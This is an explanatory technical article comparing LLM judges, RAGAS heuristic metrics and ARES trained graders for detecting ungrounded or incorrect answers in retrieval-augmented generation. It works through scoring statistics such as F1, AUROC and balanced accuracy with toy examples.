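# LLM judges and heuristic metrics such as RAGAS: how well each detects ungrounded and incorrect answers

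## Groundedness, answer correctness and the kinds of automatic grader

Many question-answering systems look up documents before they answer, and their developers need to know how often the answers are wrong or made up. Reading every answer takes too long, so they use automatic graders, which are programs that score each answer. Researchers disagree about which kind of grader to trust. One kind is the heuristic metric, a score from a fixed recipe that nobody has tuned on labelled examples. RAGAS, first published in 2023, is a popular software package of such metrics. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Lynx* that heuristic metrics such as RAGAS "perform poorly on hallucination tasks" compared with language models that read the whole answer and give a verdict. They based this claim on HaluBench, a set of about 15,000 labelled answers released with the paper. Whether it holds more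 widely depends a good deal on how one defines a hallucination and scores the graders.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering a question with a language model that first receives documents retrieved for that question. Brown, Roman and Devereux (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the technique to Meta AI in 2020. The operator splits a document collection into passages and indexes them. When a question comes in, a search program called the retriever looks for relevant passages, and the system puts the best few, called the context, into a prompt with the question. A language model then writes the answer. The document collection can supply information that the model's training data lacks, such as recent facts and a company's private files. But the model can depart from the context by adding things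 it learned in training or misreading a table, and the retriever may have fetched the wrong page.

### Two questions about one answer

An answer is grounded if the context supports every claim in it. Many papers call this faithfulness. An answer is correct if it is true, whether or not the context supports it. Graders usually check correctness by comparing the answer with a reference answer that somebody has already accepted as correct.

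Take a visitor who asks a museum's chatbot about Saturday hours. The retriever finds an old web page that gives the hours as 10 to 5. Since then the museum has moved its closing time to 6 and kept its opening time. Four replies are possible:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "It opens at 10." | "It closes at 5." |
| **Not grounded** | "It closes at 6." | "It closes at 8." |

The answer "It closes at 5" is faithful to a page that is wrong, so a groundedness grader should pass it, and the remedy is to replace the page. The answer "It closes at 6" is correct but ungrounded, because it came from the model's training data or from luck and nobody can trace it to the source. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) has a similar case, in which a model correctly names the author of *Romeo and Juliet* from a document that mentions only *Hamlet*. Users cannot verify such an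 answer against the sources, and a model that answers from memory will make errors whenever its memory is wrong. A test of correctness alone will not reveal this behavior. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) describes this problem in geographic question answering, where existing tests cannot distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

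An answer can have one of these two properties without the other, and this happens often enough to matter. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in Claude Opus 4.5's answers to questions about long recorded conversations. An Opus 4.5 judge, which did not see the reference answers, checked the claims in the answers to 240 questions against the original conversations. For the memory system that the paper proposes, an estimated 73.2% of answers were correct and fully grounded, and 17.9% were correct but not fully grounded, so about one correct answer in five failed the groundedness test. By subtraction from the reported totals, about 4.5% of answers were grounded but wrong, and roughly as many were neither grounded nor correct.

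Those decimals deserve little weight, since the researchers checked 29 disputed judgments by hand and found nine were wrong. The every-claim rule also lowers the scores of longer answers. A rival system in the same test, NEMORI, averaged 4.9 claims per answer, and only 62.2% of its answers were fully grounded. Counting only the claims in the answer itself, and not those in the surrounding explanations, raised that figure to 76.7%.

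Even a perfect grader cannot tell whether an answer is correct if it sees only the context. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports an experiment with 64 cases in which a model needed evidence it did not yet have. The model gave an unsupported answer in 21 of them, and 11 of those answers happened to be right. The split is nearly even because the experiment paired each prompt with two hidden situations, one that made the guess right and one that made it wrong. But the visible information was the same in both, so no check on support could have told the lucky answers from the others. Chauhan (2026), in *PageRecall*, found without such pairing that groundedness did not predict correctness on a small set of questions about recent research papers. One possible reason, Chauhan notes, is that the model already knew some of those papers from training.

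### What different studies call a hallucination

Researchers have used the word "hallucination" for both ungrounded and incorrect output. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace how its meaning changed in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In machine translation and then in summarization, around 2019 and 2020, it meant output that the source text did not support, even if the output was true. As language models grew more capable, it came to mean fluent statements that are false. In the paper's example, a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open-domain questions might not, because it is true.

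Researchers still haven't agreed on what "hallucination" means. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, which is close to the definition that Kim and colleagues want everyone to adopt. That definition concerns whether an answer is wrong, and an answer can be wrong whether or not the context supports it.

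Studies of RAG graders also disagree about what "hallucination" means. Ravi and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if the context does not support it, and as faithful if it agrees with the context, even when it is wrong. *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG* (Goh, Auner and colleagues, 2024), a study from the company Cleanlab, uses the word as a synonym for an incorrect response. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) also treats the task as catching incorrect responses. The answer "It closes at 5" is faithful under the first definition and a hallucination under the second. A flawless groundedness grader would therefore be marked wrong under the second definition whenever out-of-date context made an answer incorrect. From here on, "hallucination" means an answer with at least one claim that the context does not support, except where a study defines it differently.

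### The kinds of grader

Brehme, Ströhle and Breu (2025), in *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?*, reviewed 63 papers and found graders ranging from exact string matching to specially trained language models.

Word overlap is the crudest kind of automatic grader. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference answer, and exact match requires the two strings to be identical. These metrics work when the answer is a single word or number, but they easily misjudge sentences. If the reference is "The museum closes at 6 on Saturdays", the false answer "The museum closes at 5 on Saturdays" shares six of its seven words with the reference, while the true answer "Doors shut at 6 pm" shares two of five.

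Embedding similarity handles paraphrase better. A neural network turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A paraphrase such as "Doors shut at 6 pm" can therefore score well. But the sentence with the wrong hour is about the same museum and the same day as the reference, so its vector will usually point in a similar direction too.

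Prompt pipelines use a series of manually written prompts to take a language model through small steps, then combine its replies into a score with a formula. For example, the RAGAS faithfulness metric uses a model to split the answer into statements and check each against the context. The score is the fraction of statements that the context supports. This procedure is called decompose-and-verify. Another RAGAS metric, answer relevancy, also uses embedding similarity.

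A direct judge is a general language model that takes one prompt and returns one verdict or score for the whole answer. Ravi and colleagues gave the model the question, the document and the answer, with the instruction that the answer must neither add to the document nor contradict it. They asked for reasoning followed by PASS or FAIL. Goh and colleagues asked instead for a written explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 5. A developer can also include a reference answer in the prompt, and the judge then grades correctness. In the survey by Brehme and colleagues, 41 papers used a language model as a judge in some form, and direct prompting was the most common method.

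Trained graders learn the task from labelled examples. Lynx, the model in Ravi's paper, is a version of Meta's Llama 3 fine-tuned on 2,400 labelled answers, each with a written justification from GPT-4o. ARES, another evaluation package, fine-tunes much smaller judges on training data that it builds itself.

Like an LLM judge, RAGAS sends its prompts to a language model, as Ravi and colleagues mention. The claim about RAGAS therefore compares two ways of using a model, rather than text matching with modern AI. A judge gives one verdict on the whole answer, while RAGAS adds up many small verdicts. A fair test has to run both on the same underlying model. If RAGAS runs on an older model than the judge, the test partly compares the models.

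### Scoring the graders

Comparing graders requires a set of answers that people have already labelled, and a statistic. The same grader can look quite different depending on which common statistic is used, as this toy example shows. Three RAG systems, X, Y and Z, wrote ten answers. Eight are grounded and two are hallucinated, so the base rate (the share of hallucinated answers) is 20%. The grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where high means grounded, and flags anything below 0.5.

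| Answer | System | Human label | Score | Grader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | grounded | 0.95 | grounded |
| 2 | Y | grounded | 0.90 | grounded |
| 3 | X | grounded | 0.85 | grounded |
| 4 | Y | grounded | 0.80 | grounded |
| 5 | Z | grounded | 0.75 | grounded |
| 6 | X | grounded | 0.70 | grounded |
| 7 | Y | hallucinated | 0.65 | grounded (a miss) |
| 8 | Y | grounded | 0.60 | grounded |
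| 9 | X | grounded | 0.40 | hallucinated (a false alarm) |
| 10 | Z | hallucinated | 0.20 | hallucinated |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here eight of ten, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. The grader flagged answers 9 and 10, and one of them was hallucinated, so precision is 50%. Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the grader flagged, also one of two, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.5. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two inputs, so a grader that flagged all ten answers would have perfect recall and a precision of 20%, but an F1 of 0.33.

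AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores above a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Eight good answers and two bad ones make 16 pairs. Answer 10 scores below all eight good answers and answer 7 scores below six of them, so 14 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.875, where 0.5 would be chance. This is much higher than the F1 of 0.5 because F1 depends on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would catch both hallucinations with two false alarms, and F1 would rise to 0.67 without any change in the scores.

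Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. The formula is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). For example, if the grader and the human labels agree on 80% of answers, and each calls 80% of answers grounded, the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Kappa is then 0.12 / 0.32, or 0.375.

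Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree, and in this field they are mostly rankings of whole systems. The human labels rank system X first with four of four answers grounded, then Y with three of four and Z with one of two. The grader's verdicts rank Y first with four of four, then X with three of four and Z last. Two of the three pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or 0.33. A grader can misjudge many individual answers and still reach a high tau, as long as its errors are spread evenly across the systems.

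### The base-rate problem

A grader that labels every answer "grounded" can't tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones, but its accuracy is still 80% because 80% of the answers are grounded.

| Statistic | Grader in the toy set | Always "grounded" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Recall of hallucinated answers | 50% | 0% |
| F1, looking for hallucinated answers | 0.5 | 0 |
| F1, looking for grounded answers | 0.875 | 0.889 |
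| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.375 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 50% |

The two F1 rows differ only in which class counts as the target, and in one of them the useless grader gets the best score. To interpret a paper's F1 score, readers therefore need to know which class it used as the target.

Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of the grader's recall on hallucinated answers (the share it flags) and on grounded answers (the share it passes). Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using it as the main statistic for choosing a judge. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B had the higher accuracy, at 90% against 85%, but A had the higher balanced accuracy, at 81% against 75%. A judge that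 flagged nothing would have a higher accuracy than either, at 91.7%.

The researchers also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The order of these statistics is more informative than the size of the gaps, because the simulation drew the judges' error rates uniformly from 0 to 1, which poorly represents real judges. The researchers reject kappa for this purpose, partly because it also changes with the base rate. They also see no reason to correct for chance when the human labels are the truth rather than a second opinion, though this argument is weaker when the labels are unreliable.

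The same arithmetic applies when a grader moves from a benchmark to real use. The toy grader catches half of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flags one grounded answer in eight. If those two rates stay fixed while the base rate changes, the headline numbers move a long way:

| Base rate | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Accuracy of always "grounded" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 80% | 0.62 | 50% |
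| 20% | 80% | 50% | 0.50 | 80% |
| 5% | 86% | 17% | 0.26 | 95% |

A grader might have 80% precision in a study with equal numbers of good and bad answers. If a developer then ran it on a system that hallucinates one time in twenty, five of every six answers it flagged would be false alarms. Its accuracy would be higher than in the study, while its balanced accuracy would still be 69%.

Errors of this kind also shrink the measured differences between systems. Collot and colleagues give the hallucination rate that a grader will report as recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate). Suppose one system hallucinates in 20% of its answers and another in 10%. The toy grader would report 20% for the first, which is correct by coincidence, and 16.25% for the second, reducing the ten-point gap to 3.75 points.

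## RAGAS: how its scores are computed and its first test against direct judging

Es, James and colleagues (2023) designed *RAGAS* to grade RAG systems without reference answers, which developers usually don't have while they are still building a system. The scores therefore use only the question, the context and the answer. Some earlier methods used the probability a model had assigned to each word, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not give users those probabilities. The researchers also cited experiments in which language models struggled to detect hallucinations when given an ordinary prompt, so they gave the model a series of smaller tasks and had a program do the arithmetic. They ran all their prompts on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model that was current in 2023.

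RAGAS originally had three metrics. Faithfulness compares the answer with the context, answer relevance compares the answer with the question, and context relevance compares the context with the question. None of them measures whether an answer is correct, but the package later gained a correctness score that uses a reference answer.

### Faithfulness

The faithfulness metric is a decompose-and-verify procedure that takes two prompts and a division. The splitting prompt gives the model the question and the answer and asks for "one or more statements from each sentence". The checking prompt supplies the context and the whole list of statements. For each statement the model writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, Yes if the context supports the statement and No if it does not. A program counts the verdicts and computes

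F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that got a Yes.

Suppose the museum's old web page also mentions free entry for children under 12 and a café on the ground floor. The chatbot replies: "On Saturdays the museum opens at 10 and closes at 5. Children under 12 get in free. The café is on the ground floor and serves lunch until 3." The page has nothing about lunch.

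| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10 on Saturdays. | Yes |
| The museum closes at 5 on Saturdays. | Yes |
| Children under 12 get into the museum free. | Yes |
| The museum's café is on the ground floor. | Yes |
| The museum's café serves lunch until 3. | No |

Four of the five statements have support, so F = 4/5 = 0.8. The outdated closing time rightly gets a Yes, because the old page supports it.

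The score depends on how the model splits the answer as well as on what the answer contains. The splitting prompt does not fix the number of statements per sentence, and small differences at this step change the result:

| What happens | F |
|---|---|
| The model puts both café facts into one statement, which fails | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| The model adds a statement that the museum has a café | 5/6 = 0.83 |
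| The model leaves out the lunch statement | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| The model shortens "children under 12" to "children", and that statement fails | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| The model splits correctly but wrongly accepts the lunch statement | 5/5 = 1.00 |

The first two rows split the same answer in two reasonable ways, and their scores differ by eight points even though neither row involves a mistake.

Lost qualifiers can hide an error as well as create one. If the chatbot had wrongly put the age limit at 16 and the model reduced this to "Some children get in free", the statement would pass. Splitting can also drop words that connect two facts. For example, the context might report that the museum closed early on Friday and that its director resigned that day, while the answer is "The museum closed early because its director resigned." Splitting this into a statement about the closure and a statement about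 the resignation gives F = 1, although the context doesn't support the "because". A direct judge sees the whole sentence, so it might catch the error. Pronouns also cause trouble, because "It serves lunch until 3" means little on its own, and later versions of the splitting prompt include an instruction to avoid them.

The checking step requires deciding how much inference to allow. The package's documentation, which spells the name "Ragas", gives an example in *Modifying prompts in metrics*. The context describes machine learning as a field that enables systems to learn from data, and the statement to check is that machine learning uses statistical techniques. The sample verdict is 0 (unsupported) because the context never mentions statistics, but a reader could reasonably argue that learning from data implies statistics. The printed instruction for this step is to judge whether the statement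 "can be directly inferred" from the context, so the verdict depends on how the model interprets "directly". The model may also rely on its training to accept a true statement that the context does not contain.

A more basic problem is that F is an average. One invented claim makes an answer a hallucination, yet the answer scores 0.8 if it has five statements and 0.95 if it has twenty. Padding an answer with supported facts therefore raises its score. Every statement also has equal weight, so an invented lunch hour lowers the score as much as an invented closing time, even if the visitor asked only about the closing time.

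A developer could avoid the averaging problem by flagging every answer with F below 1, but then a single checking mistake would be enough to flag a grounded answer. If the model wrongly rejects 2% of supported statements, and these mistakes are independent, the probability of a false alarm is 2% for a grounded answer with one statement and 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, for one with ten. Any cut-off below 1 would miss some hallucinated answers, and the 2023 paper does not recommend one.

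In return, the developer gets a list of the statements that failed, with a short reason for each. Someone who sees "The museum's café serves lunch until 3: No" can quickly check that statement against the page. A score of 8 out of 10 from a direct judge doesn't show which statements failed, though the judge can explain its score if the prompt asks it to.

### Answer relevance

Answer relevance works backwards from the answer. The model reads the answer and writes n questions that it could be answering. The score is the average embedding similarity between these questions and the user's real one, which the researchers computed with the model text-embedding-ada-002:

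AR = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the real question and qᵢ is the i-th generated one. A good answer should make the original question easy to reconstruct. Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the documentation page for the current version of the metric, gives an example question about where France is and what its capital is. A model given the answer "France is in western Europe" would generate questions about location only. These are less similar to the real question than questions about both location and capital, so the incomplete answer gets a lower score.

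Suppose a visitor asks when the museum closes on Saturdays, and the chatbot replies, "The museum closes at 5 on Saturdays." The model might generate three questions about Saturday closing time, with similarities to the visitor's question of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, for an average of 0.95. If the chatbot invented a closing time of 8 instead, the model could generate the same three questions, and the score would still be 0.95. The formula uses neither the context nor a reference answer, so the score cannot show that the hour is invented. The metric penalizes incomplete and redundant answers, and Es and colleagues state that it does not take factuality into account.

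Using this score to detect hallucinations could even do harm. A reimplementation in NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy* adds a rule, absent from the 2023 paper, that sets the score to zero if the model labels the answer as noncommittal every time it generates a question. A chatbot that honestly replies "The page doesn't give the closing time" could therefore score 0, while one that makes up a time scores 0.95.

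The score is also hard to interpret on its own. In the documentation's sample run, the question is when the first Super Bowl was, and an answer that gives only the correct date scores 0.917. That answer is direct and complete, so the score doesn't mean that 8% of it is irrelevant. Scores usually lie between 0 and 1, but they can in principle fall below zero because they are based on cosine similarity.

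### Context relevance

Context relevance grades the retriever. The model copies out the sentences of the context that could help answer the question, without changing them, or returns "Insufficient Information" if there are none. The score is

CR = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context

If the museum's page has ten sentences and two of them give the Saturday hours, CR is 0.2. Es and colleagues wanted to penalize surplus text because long prompts cost more and models make poorer use of information in the middle of a long passage. But the retriever in this example gave the model everything it needed, so the answer can be perfect despite the low CR. If the retriever returned only the two sentences with the old hours, CR would be high and the answer could be false.

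This metric relies on the model to choose the same sentences a person would, and on the program to count sentences consistently. The researchers found it the hardest of the three to score accurately. ChatGPT often struggled to select the crucial sentences, especially from longer contexts.

### The WikiEval test

The researchers knew of no public dataset with the human judgments they needed to test the metrics, so they made one, WikiEval, from 50 Wikipedia pages. The pages covered events since the start of 2022, after the model's reported training cutoff. ChatGPT wrote one question from each page's introduction, then answered it with that introduction as context.

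In each test, two annotators chose between two items. For faithfulness, ChatGPT also answered the question without any context, and the annotators chose the answer that was more faithful to the page. For answer relevance, the researchers told ChatGPT to write a second, incomplete answer. For context relevance, they padded the introduction with sentences from other pages that linked to it, or had ChatGPT extend it where no such pages existed. The annotators agreed on about 95% of the choices for faithfulness and context relevance and about 90% for answer relevance, and settled the rest by discussion.

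The researchers compared RAGAS with two direct judges that used the same model. One scored each item from 0 to 10, using a definition of the quality being judged. The other ranked both items in a single prompt. The table gives the share of choices on which each method agreed with the annotators, where guessing would get 0.5.

| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
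| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Direct score, 0–10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Direct ranking | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

In the first published comparison, decomposition beat direct judging on every measure, the opposite of what Ravi and colleagues reported a year later. On faithfulness, RAGAS agreed with the final labels about as often as the two annotators had agreed with each other.

The small sample alone probably doesn't explain RAGAS's lead on faithfulness. With 50 questions, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.98 for RAGAS and from about 0.58 to 0.83 for the direct score. The lead on context relevance amounts to three or four questions, which could easily be luck. Two scores in the table, 0.95 and 0.63, don't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 50. The researchers don't explain this, but they may have averaged several runs or given half points for ties.

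### Problems with the design

The faithfulness test was easy. The less faithful answer usually came from a model that had not seen the page and was answering a question about events after its training. It had to guess or be vague, while a model with the context could copy names, dates and whole phrases from it. In a working RAG system, the model has the context and departs from it in one detail, as the museum chatbot did with lunch. WikiEval contains few such errors, if any, because of how the researchers produced the less faithful answers.

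Later work shows how easy this test was. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, reused WikiEval to test graders built on small open models. Their results table also lists K-precision, the share of the answer's words that occur in the context. K-precision uses no language model, yet it scored 0.96 on faithfulness, against 0.95 for RAGAS. Because word counting does this well on the test, RAGAS's score cannot show that its splitting and checking are accurate.

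It also casts doubt on the direct judges' results. If counting words solves the task, a language model that reads both answers should do much better than 0.54. Es and colleagues warned that the order of two answers can influence a model's choice between them, but they do not mention repeating the comparison with the order reversed. A model that usually chose whichever answer came first would score near chance, even if it could tell the answers apart. The ranking judge's below-chance score of 0.40 on answer relevance also suggests that something other than answer quality was driving its choices.

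When the 0–10 judge gave both answers the same score, the researchers picked the winner at random. This is reasonable in itself, since the judge had failed to separate the answers, but they don't report how often it happened. Without that number, the published figure of 72% is hard to interpret. A judge that tied on 56% of pairs and ranked the rest correctly would get 72%, because random picks would get half the ties right (44% + 28%). That judge would need a finer scale. A judge with no ties would get the same result by preferring the wrong answer in 28% of pairs, which would mean it was bad at the task.

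Ispas and colleagues handle ties by reporting three scores. The worst case counts a tie as a failure, the middle case gives it half a point, and the best case counts it as a success. The imaginary judge with 56% ties would score 0.44, 0.72 and 1.00. RAGAS can also produce ties, for example when every statement in both answers passes. Es and colleagues describe random tie-breaking only for the 0–10 scores, so it is unclear how they treated ties between RAGAS scores. Ispas and colleagues list both the 0.95 and the 0.96 for K-precision in their best-case column.

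Besides splitting the answer, RAGAS asked the model to explain each verdict before giving it, whereas the printed prompt for the 0–10 judge asks only for a score. Models of that period often did better when they wrote out some reasoning first, so part of RAGAS's lead may come from the explanations rather than the splitting. Testing a judge that explained its reasoning before scoring the whole answer would have separated the two effects. The judges that Ravi and colleagues and Goh and colleagues tested in 2024 did work that way.

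Choosing between two answers is also easier than the task developers usually have, which is deciding whether a monitoring system should flag a single answer. On WikiEval, a grader could score the good answers 0.3 and the bad ones 0.2, or 0.95 and 0.9, and get perfect accuracy either way. The test also compares only answers to the same question, so it does not show whether a bad answer to an easy question scores below a good answer to a hard one, a comparison that AUROC would include. The experiment does not test a cut-off, a false-alarm rate or a realistic base rate.

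In the context relevance test, adding sentences to a passage enlarges the denominator of CR. If the model extracts the same sentences from both versions, the padded one should score lower, so RAGAS should almost always choose correctly. RAGAS agreed with the annotators only 70% of the time, which suggests that the extraction often went wrong.

The test shows only that, on gpt-3.5-turbo-16k in 2023, splitting an answer and checking the pieces was better at recognizing answers written without the source than asking for a quick score. Researchers kept working with the dataset after stronger models arrived, and *RAG-Zeval* (2025) used it as the benchmark for judging faithfulness. RAGAS scores 0.95 on it and word counting scores 0.96, so a new grader can get only two or three more questions right.

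### The package in 2026

RAGAS is now a much larger package than the one in the paper. Version 0.4.3 was released in January 2026 (Ragas, 2026), and the package's download page still listed it as the current release in November (Ragas, *Supercharge Your LLM Application Evaluations*). The faithfulness metric still uses the paper's formula (Ragas, *Faithfulness*).

The paper used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k as its grader, and version 0.2 of the package used gpt-4o-mini by default, according to Ragas' documentation at the time. The current setup function has no default. According to Ragas' *LLMs*, the user must name a model and supply a connection to the company that runs it, which can be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or one of many others. The sample code still mostly names gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a developer who copies it in late 2026 gets a grader far weaker than the best available. An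 older evaluation function also remains, though the maintainers plan to remove it. According to Ragas' *Evaluation*, it uses a default model if the user doesn't choose one, and it normally returns a blank instead of a score when a metric fails on an answer.

Two papers that report RAGAS faithfulness may therefore have used quite different graders, such as models released two years apart, and a reader cannot compare their results without knowing which models they used.

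In version 0.4, users can also replace the splitting or checking instructions in the prompts, add examples from law or medicine, or have a model translate the prompts into another language. Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* says that examples from the user's own field improve accuracy by 10–20%. The maintainers cite no experiment for that figure, and a single range is unlikely to hold for every model and subject.

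The package can also automate this tuning. Ragas' *Optimizers API Reference* describes two programs that search for better prompts using answers that people have already scored. The simpler one writes variations of an instruction, tests each on the scored answers, and combines the best to produce the next round. The other, built on a toolkit called DSPy, also searches for good examples to put in the prompt, and needs about 335 calls to a language model with its default settings. The maintainers recommend at least 20 to 50 scored answers and quote accuracy gains of 5–8% for the simpler program and 8–12% for the other, again without data. Twenty answers is very few. If four of them are hallucinated, one prompt can look much better than another by catching just one more.

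Once the prompts are tuned on labelled answers, the metric is no longer heuristic, so a result for RAGAS with its standard prompts may not apply to a tuned version. A direct judge's prompt is just as easy to tune, so a fair comparison would tune both or neither.

The maintainers have also added direct judges. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* describes one called Response Groundedness, which gives the model the context and the whole answer and asks for a rating of 0 (not grounded), 1 (partly grounded) or 2 (fully grounded). It asks twice, with differently worded prompts, then halves each rating and averages the results. For the museum answer with the invented lunch hour, two ratings of 1 would give 0.5, compared with 0.8 from the faithfulness metric. The two metrics make the same number of model calls, but the judge uses less text and does not explain its ratings. Its score can take only five values,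 so it would often produce ties in a test like WikiEval.

For context relevance, the maintainers dropped the original method. The package now asks for two direct ratings of the context from 0 to 2, and the documentation describes this as a deliberate change that is more reliable and avoids errors in finding sentence boundaries. The change is consistent with the trouble Es and colleagues had in 2023. It also changes what the score measures. The museum page with two useful sentences out of ten scored 0.2 under the old formula, but it fully answers the question, so a judge could well rate it 2 both times, for a score of 1. The migration guide still describes the metric as the percentage of the context that is relevant, which fits the old formula but not the new ratings.

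In another variant of the faithfulness metric, a general language model still splits the answer into statements, but HHEM-2.1-Open checks them against the context. HHEM-2.1-Open is a small classifier that Vectara trained to detect hallucinations. It is free and can run on an ordinary processor. It can't correct a bad split, so if the general model leaves out the lunch hour, the classifier doesn't check it and the answer still scores 1.

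## ARES and RAGBench: small trained graders compared with RAGAS

RAGAS uses the same standard prompts whether the documents are legal contracts or television manuals. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) objected to these "heuristic hand-written prompts" in *ARES* and built an alternative within months of RAGAS's release. ARES trains small graders on the developer's own documents, then uses a few hundred human labels to correct the graders' average scores. It beat RAGAS in their tests, but they did not compare the two on faithfulness. RAGBench, a dataset from 2024, made that comparison possible.

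### How ARES trains its graders

ARES needs a collection of passages, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more human-labelled examples. It uses the language model FLAN-T5 XXL to generate a question about a passage, then an answer. ARES keeps the question only if a search for it returns the original passage as the top result.

For a positive example, the model might write "When does the museum close on Saturdays?" and "At 5" from the museum's old web page. ARES also makes negative examples, half of them weak and half strong. A weak negative pairs the question with an answer written for another passage, such as "In 1897." For a strong negative, FLAN-T5 writes an answer that contradicts the passage, such as "At 8." A grader trained only on weak negatives could succeed by checking only whether the answer was on topic. For context relevance, the weak negatives are random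 passages. The strong ones come from the same document as the right passage or, if that document has no others, from the ten most similar passages in a keyword search.

ARES then trains three copies of DeBERTa-v3-Large, a model with about 300 million parameters, on these examples. Each copy gives a yes or no grade for one measure: context relevance, answer faithfulness or answer relevance. The faithfulness grader's negative examples are answers that are off topic or flatly wrong, so few are likely to resemble the chatbot's reply, which had one invented lunch hour among four supported facts.

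### Prediction-powered inference

If a grader is too lenient, the average of its verdicts will be too high for every system. ARES corrects for this with prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a pass rate, the estimate is

judge's rate on unlabelled answers − (judge's rate on labelled answers − humans' rate on labelled answers)

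Suppose the judge passes 85% of the unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, the judge passes 84% and humans pass 78%, so the judge is six points too lenient. The corrected estimate is 85 − (84 − 78) = 79%.

The 95% confidence interval around this estimate is

± 1.96 × √(s²(judge − human) / n + s²(judge) / N)

Here n is the number of labelled answers and N is the number of unlabelled ones. The first variance is that of the difference between the human and judge verdicts on each labelled answer, and the second is that of the judge's verdicts. If N is 5,000 and the judge disagrees with the humans on 20 of the 200 labelled answers, the interval is 79% ± 4.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 78% ± 5.7, so adding the judge narrows the interval about as much as 140 more human labels would. If the judge disagreed with the humans on 40 answers, the interval would be ± 6.2, and the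 developer would do better to ignore the judge. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge less weight when it is unreliable, so the interval is essentially never wider than with the labels alone.

An ARES estimate can be less precise than one from human labels alone. Socket's *ARES*, a copy of the package's instructions, includes a sample run with 300 human labels and a judge that was right 78.9% of the time. The estimate was 60.6%, close to the true 60%, with an interval from 54.7% to 66.4%. That is ± 5.9 points, compared with about ± 5.5 for the 300 human labels alone.

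PPI works with any judge, however bad, but its basic form assumes that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same population. If a developer labels answers from an old chatbot and applies the correction to a new one that makes different mistakes, the estimate can be wrong. The labelled answers should also play no part in training the judge. ARES uses them to decide when to stop training, though the effect is probably small. PPI has since become popular for evaluating AI systems, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) cites eight papers from 2024 to 2026 that use it with LLM judges.

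### The comparison with RAGAS

To test whether ARES could rank systems, the researchers made imitation systems of known quality. They assembled nine sets of questions, passages and answers from each of six public datasets. The share of good items rose from 70% in the worst set to 90% in the best, in steps of 2.5 percentage points. The bad items contained passages or answers taken from elsewhere in the data.

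The ARES paper compares ARES with two methods that run on GPT-3.5: RAGAS and a direct judge. The table gives averages over the six datasets. Accuracy is the share of single items a method grades correctly, and Kendall's tau measures how closely its ranking of the nine systems matches the correct ranking.

| Method | Context relevance, accuracy | Context relevance, tau | Answer relevance, accuracy | Answer relevance, tau |
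|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | 23.3% | 0.87 | 73.7% | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 judge | 74.5% | 0.82 | 73.0% | 0.90 |
| ARES | 83.2% | 0.92 | 88.0% | 0.92 |

ARES scored highest in every column. But about 80% of the items were good, so a grader that always answered "yes" would get about 80% accuracy. RAGAS and the GPT-3.5 judge both scored below that on both qualities, and ARES was only three points above it on context relevance.

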